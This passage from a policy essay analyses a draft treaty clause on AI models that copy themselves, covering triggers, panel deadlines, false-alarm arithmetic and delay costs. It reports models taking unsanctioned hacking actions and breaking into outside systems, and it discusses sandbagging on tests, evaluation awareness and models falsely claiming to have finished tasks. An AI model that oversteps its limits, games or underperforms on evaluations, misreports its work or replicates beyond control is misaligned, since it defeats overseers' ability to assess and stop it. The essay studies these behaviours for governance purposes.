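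6. The Panel has nine members. The United States and China appoint three each, and the other Parties elect three. It decides by five votes, within 14 days of a first alarm and within three days of receiving evidence of an event. If it misses a deadline, restrictions on access continue but no suspension begins.
7. A suspended model may return to use when the developer has explained the cause, the model with its safeguards has failed to replicate in 300 new attempts run by people who did not design the repair, and the developer has shut down all known copies or the Panel finds that further suspension would not help to remove them. The Panel shall decide within 21 days of an application. If it does not, any suspension of successors ends and the suspension of the model continues.
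8. A Party may end a suspension of successors, but no other duty, if the Panel finds that a foreign developer is training a comparable model without equivalent restrictions and 30 days of consultation have not stopped it. The suspension resumes if the foreign developer complies.
9. The Panel may amend the Annex, which contains the reference model and the tests, by seven votes. It shall first run the old and new tests on the same models. Amendments take effect after 30 days and do not apply to a model that has already caused a first alarm. Any other change requires ratification.

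Schedule of responses:

| Response | When the duty begins | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notify: tell the national regulator, which tells the Panel and the other Parties | A first alarm, a failed attempt at unauthorised replication, or credible evidence of a successful one | 24 hours |
| Restrict access: vetted users only, no internet access, no release of weights | A first alarm or credible evidence of an event | 24 hours |
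| Suspend the model: stop all use and training except approved repairs and investigation | The Panel finds that either trigger has taken effect | 24 hours |
| Suspend training of successors: stop work on models derived from it or likely to match it at replication | The Panel confirms an event, or the model has not returned to use within 60 days of a finding on capability | 7 days |

### What counts as copying

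The definition requires permission from both the model's operator and the owners of the computers it copies itself to, because one may agree without the other. It therefore covers a model that rents a server with money it has earned, since the cloud company has agreed to the sale but the operator has not agreed to the copy. It also covers a model that spreads through other people's computers on the orders of a criminal operator, since the owners have not agreed.

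An agent that opens more sessions on its developer's servers does not meet the definition, since the developer can end them all. Nolan points out that the largest models have to run in data centres, where developers can monitor them and shut them down. Developers can't shut down a small model with public weights this way, so the testing duty applies to models of any size. The compute limits in the pause proposals would not cover a model of a few billion parameters.

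The number of attempts matters as much as the difficulty of the tasks. A model that succeeds in 15 percent of attempts has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 96 percent chance in twenty. If the draft required success in most attempts, this model would almost never set off an alarm, even though a system that can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The pass mark should also leave time for the response, as the formula drawn from the Iran deal implies.

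The capability trigger needs a second test because Kurtzer's objection is a good one. Success against machines with no passwords justifies caution, but it would be hard to stop a company's main product on that evidence alone.

### Why the clause needs a behaviour trigger as well

A model might be able to copy itself and never try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the British institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose. Conversely, a model that tests have cleared might still replicate in conditions that nobody simulated.

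Evidence of behaviour might come from incidents during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The British testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time. Under the draft, such actions would meet the behaviour trigger only if the model had installed a copy of itself. A separate clause on hacking should cover the other actions. The draft's ban on internet access during tests would make accidents like this less likely, but it would also make the tests less realistic.

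Because the deadlines run from the first credible evidence, the draft also requires developers to search their logs for it. Even an honest search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth case there, dating from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A treaty should penalise developers for ignoring the approved search method, but not for finding an incident late despite following it.

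### False alarms and missed models

Suppose developers test 40 models, two of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. On average, it produces 1.6 correct alarms (2 × 0.8) and 1.9 false ones (38 × 0.05). More than half of the alarms are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

The effect of a second test depends on how the treaty combines the results. The table assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

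| Rule for raising the final alarm | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 54% |
| Either of two identical tests | 1.92 | 3.71 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Both of two identical tests | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 7% |
| First test, then a more thorough one that catches 95% and wrongly flags 10% | 1.52 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 11% |

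Requiring two identical tests to agree before suspending a model removes almost all the false alarms, but also some of the true ones. Compared with a single test, this rule avoids about 1.8 wrongful suspensions and misses an extra 0.32 dangerous models. It is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than about six times as bad as wrongly suspending a safe one, and anyone who takes the danger of loose copies seriously would consider it worse than that. The draft therefore gives the second test more attempts and different tasks, which raises the break-even ratio to about 21.

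The tasks have to differ because similar tests produce similar errors. A model that spreads across one simplified network will probably spread across another, even if real defences would stop it. If half of the first test's false alarms recurred in an identical second test, around 40 percent of the final alarms would still be false.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many models are dangerous. If ten of the 40 models were dangerous, a single test would give eight correct alarms and 1.5 false ones, so only 16 percent of alarms would be false. As models improve and more of them become dangerous, a second test will prevent fewer false alarms and lead to more dangerous models being missed. The Panel should expect to revise the procedure for this reason alone.

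### What delay costs

The draft allows 14 days for the second test, during which access to the model stays restricted. In the example, safe models face about 27 days of needless restriction (1.9 × 14). They would lose about 114 days of all use and training if each first alarm led directly to a 60-day suspension, compared with about 11 days with the thorough second test.

If a false alarm leads to restricted access, the restriction is tolerable because companies already impose it on themselves. Anthropic offers one model in two forms, with Fable 5.1 available to everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. Fable's filters block some harmless requests, which the company accepts in return for a wider safety margin.

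Restricting access also delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, but only briefly. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a Chinese model with public weights had comparable hacking skills. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. A duty that applied only to American developers would have produced the same delay.

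Fourteen days would be far too long once copies were spreading. Zhou and Freeman think a replicator built on small models would take days to double. If it doubled every three days, the number of copies would grow about 25-fold in two weeks, but would only double in the three days the draft gives the Panel to confirm an event.

Suspending the original model would prevent further escapes and give investigators time to find the cause, but it would not remove copies that had already escaped. Removing those copies depends on the owners of infected computers, so the draft requires all Parties to share information. Some copies may survive anyway. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

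### Models that fail tests on purpose

All of these calculations assume that a dangerous model performs as well as it can on the tests, rather than deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. If one of the two dangerous models sandbagged in every test, the first test would catch 0.8 dangerous models on average instead of 1.6, and 70 percent of its alarms would be false. The second test could not help, because the same model would sandbag on that one too. The Panel would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the industry had become safer.

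The same problem undermines the test for resumption. If a model fails to replicate in 300 attempts, the Panel can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 1 percent, provided the model isn't sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails all 300 attempts may still be able to replicate.

UK AISI has confirmed that models can subtly underperform when told to, and that automated monitors can miss it. It had not caught any model doing so intentionally without being told. But some models in the RepliBench tests noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, while others claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with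 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits did not measure replication, so these figures cannot be used in the calculation above, and no one has better figures.

The draft lets the Panel treat deliberate underperformance as a positive result, but this introduces new errors. The British institute found that its detectors became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because sandbagging is hard for monitors to distinguish from honest mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 38 safe models would bring back the 1.9 false alarms that the second test was supposed to remove. I would still include the provision, with a high standard of evidence, because without it a developer would have little reason to investigate a suspiciously weak result.

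The behaviour trigger does not rely on a model's performance in tests, so it is the main protection against a model that sandbags successfully. It takes effect only after a copy exists.

### The judge, the exception and later changes

The voting rule prevents either the United States or China from deciding a case alone. If an American model causes an alarm, the three Chinese members need two elected members to reach five votes, and the three American members need two elected members to block a finding. Both governments will therefore fight over who is elected. For the second test, the home regulator could run the model on the developer's computers while the Panel chose the tasks and watched, so the weights would never leave the country.

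The default outcomes are compromises. If the Panel fails to decide, the model stays under restriction, so a government cannot get its model fully released by obstructing the process, and a rival cannot get the model halted by stalling. Once the Panel has suspended a model, delay keeps that model out of use but frees its successors. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports Anthropic's view that a useful slowdown would need clear rules for ending a pause as well as for starting one. The clause's test for resumption is definite, but its first condition may be hard to meet because developers often cannot explain why a model did something.

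The exception covers only the training of successors, where a careless rival might gain a lasting lead. A rival's carelessness does not justify continuing to run a model that has already copied itself onto other people's computers. The exception also requires a finding by the Panel, so a government cannot invoke it based only on its own intelligence. Governments that trust their intelligence agencies more than an international body will dislike this requirement, and it may be the first part that negotiators try to weaken.

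Amending the tests takes seven votes, so either country's three members can block a change by voting together. A deadlock usually does little harm, because an unchanged test flags more models as they improve, which makes the clause stricter. It would do more harm if models had learned to recognise a test. The Panel would need to replace that test quickly, but a country whose own model had benefited from the flaw would have a reason to vote against the change.
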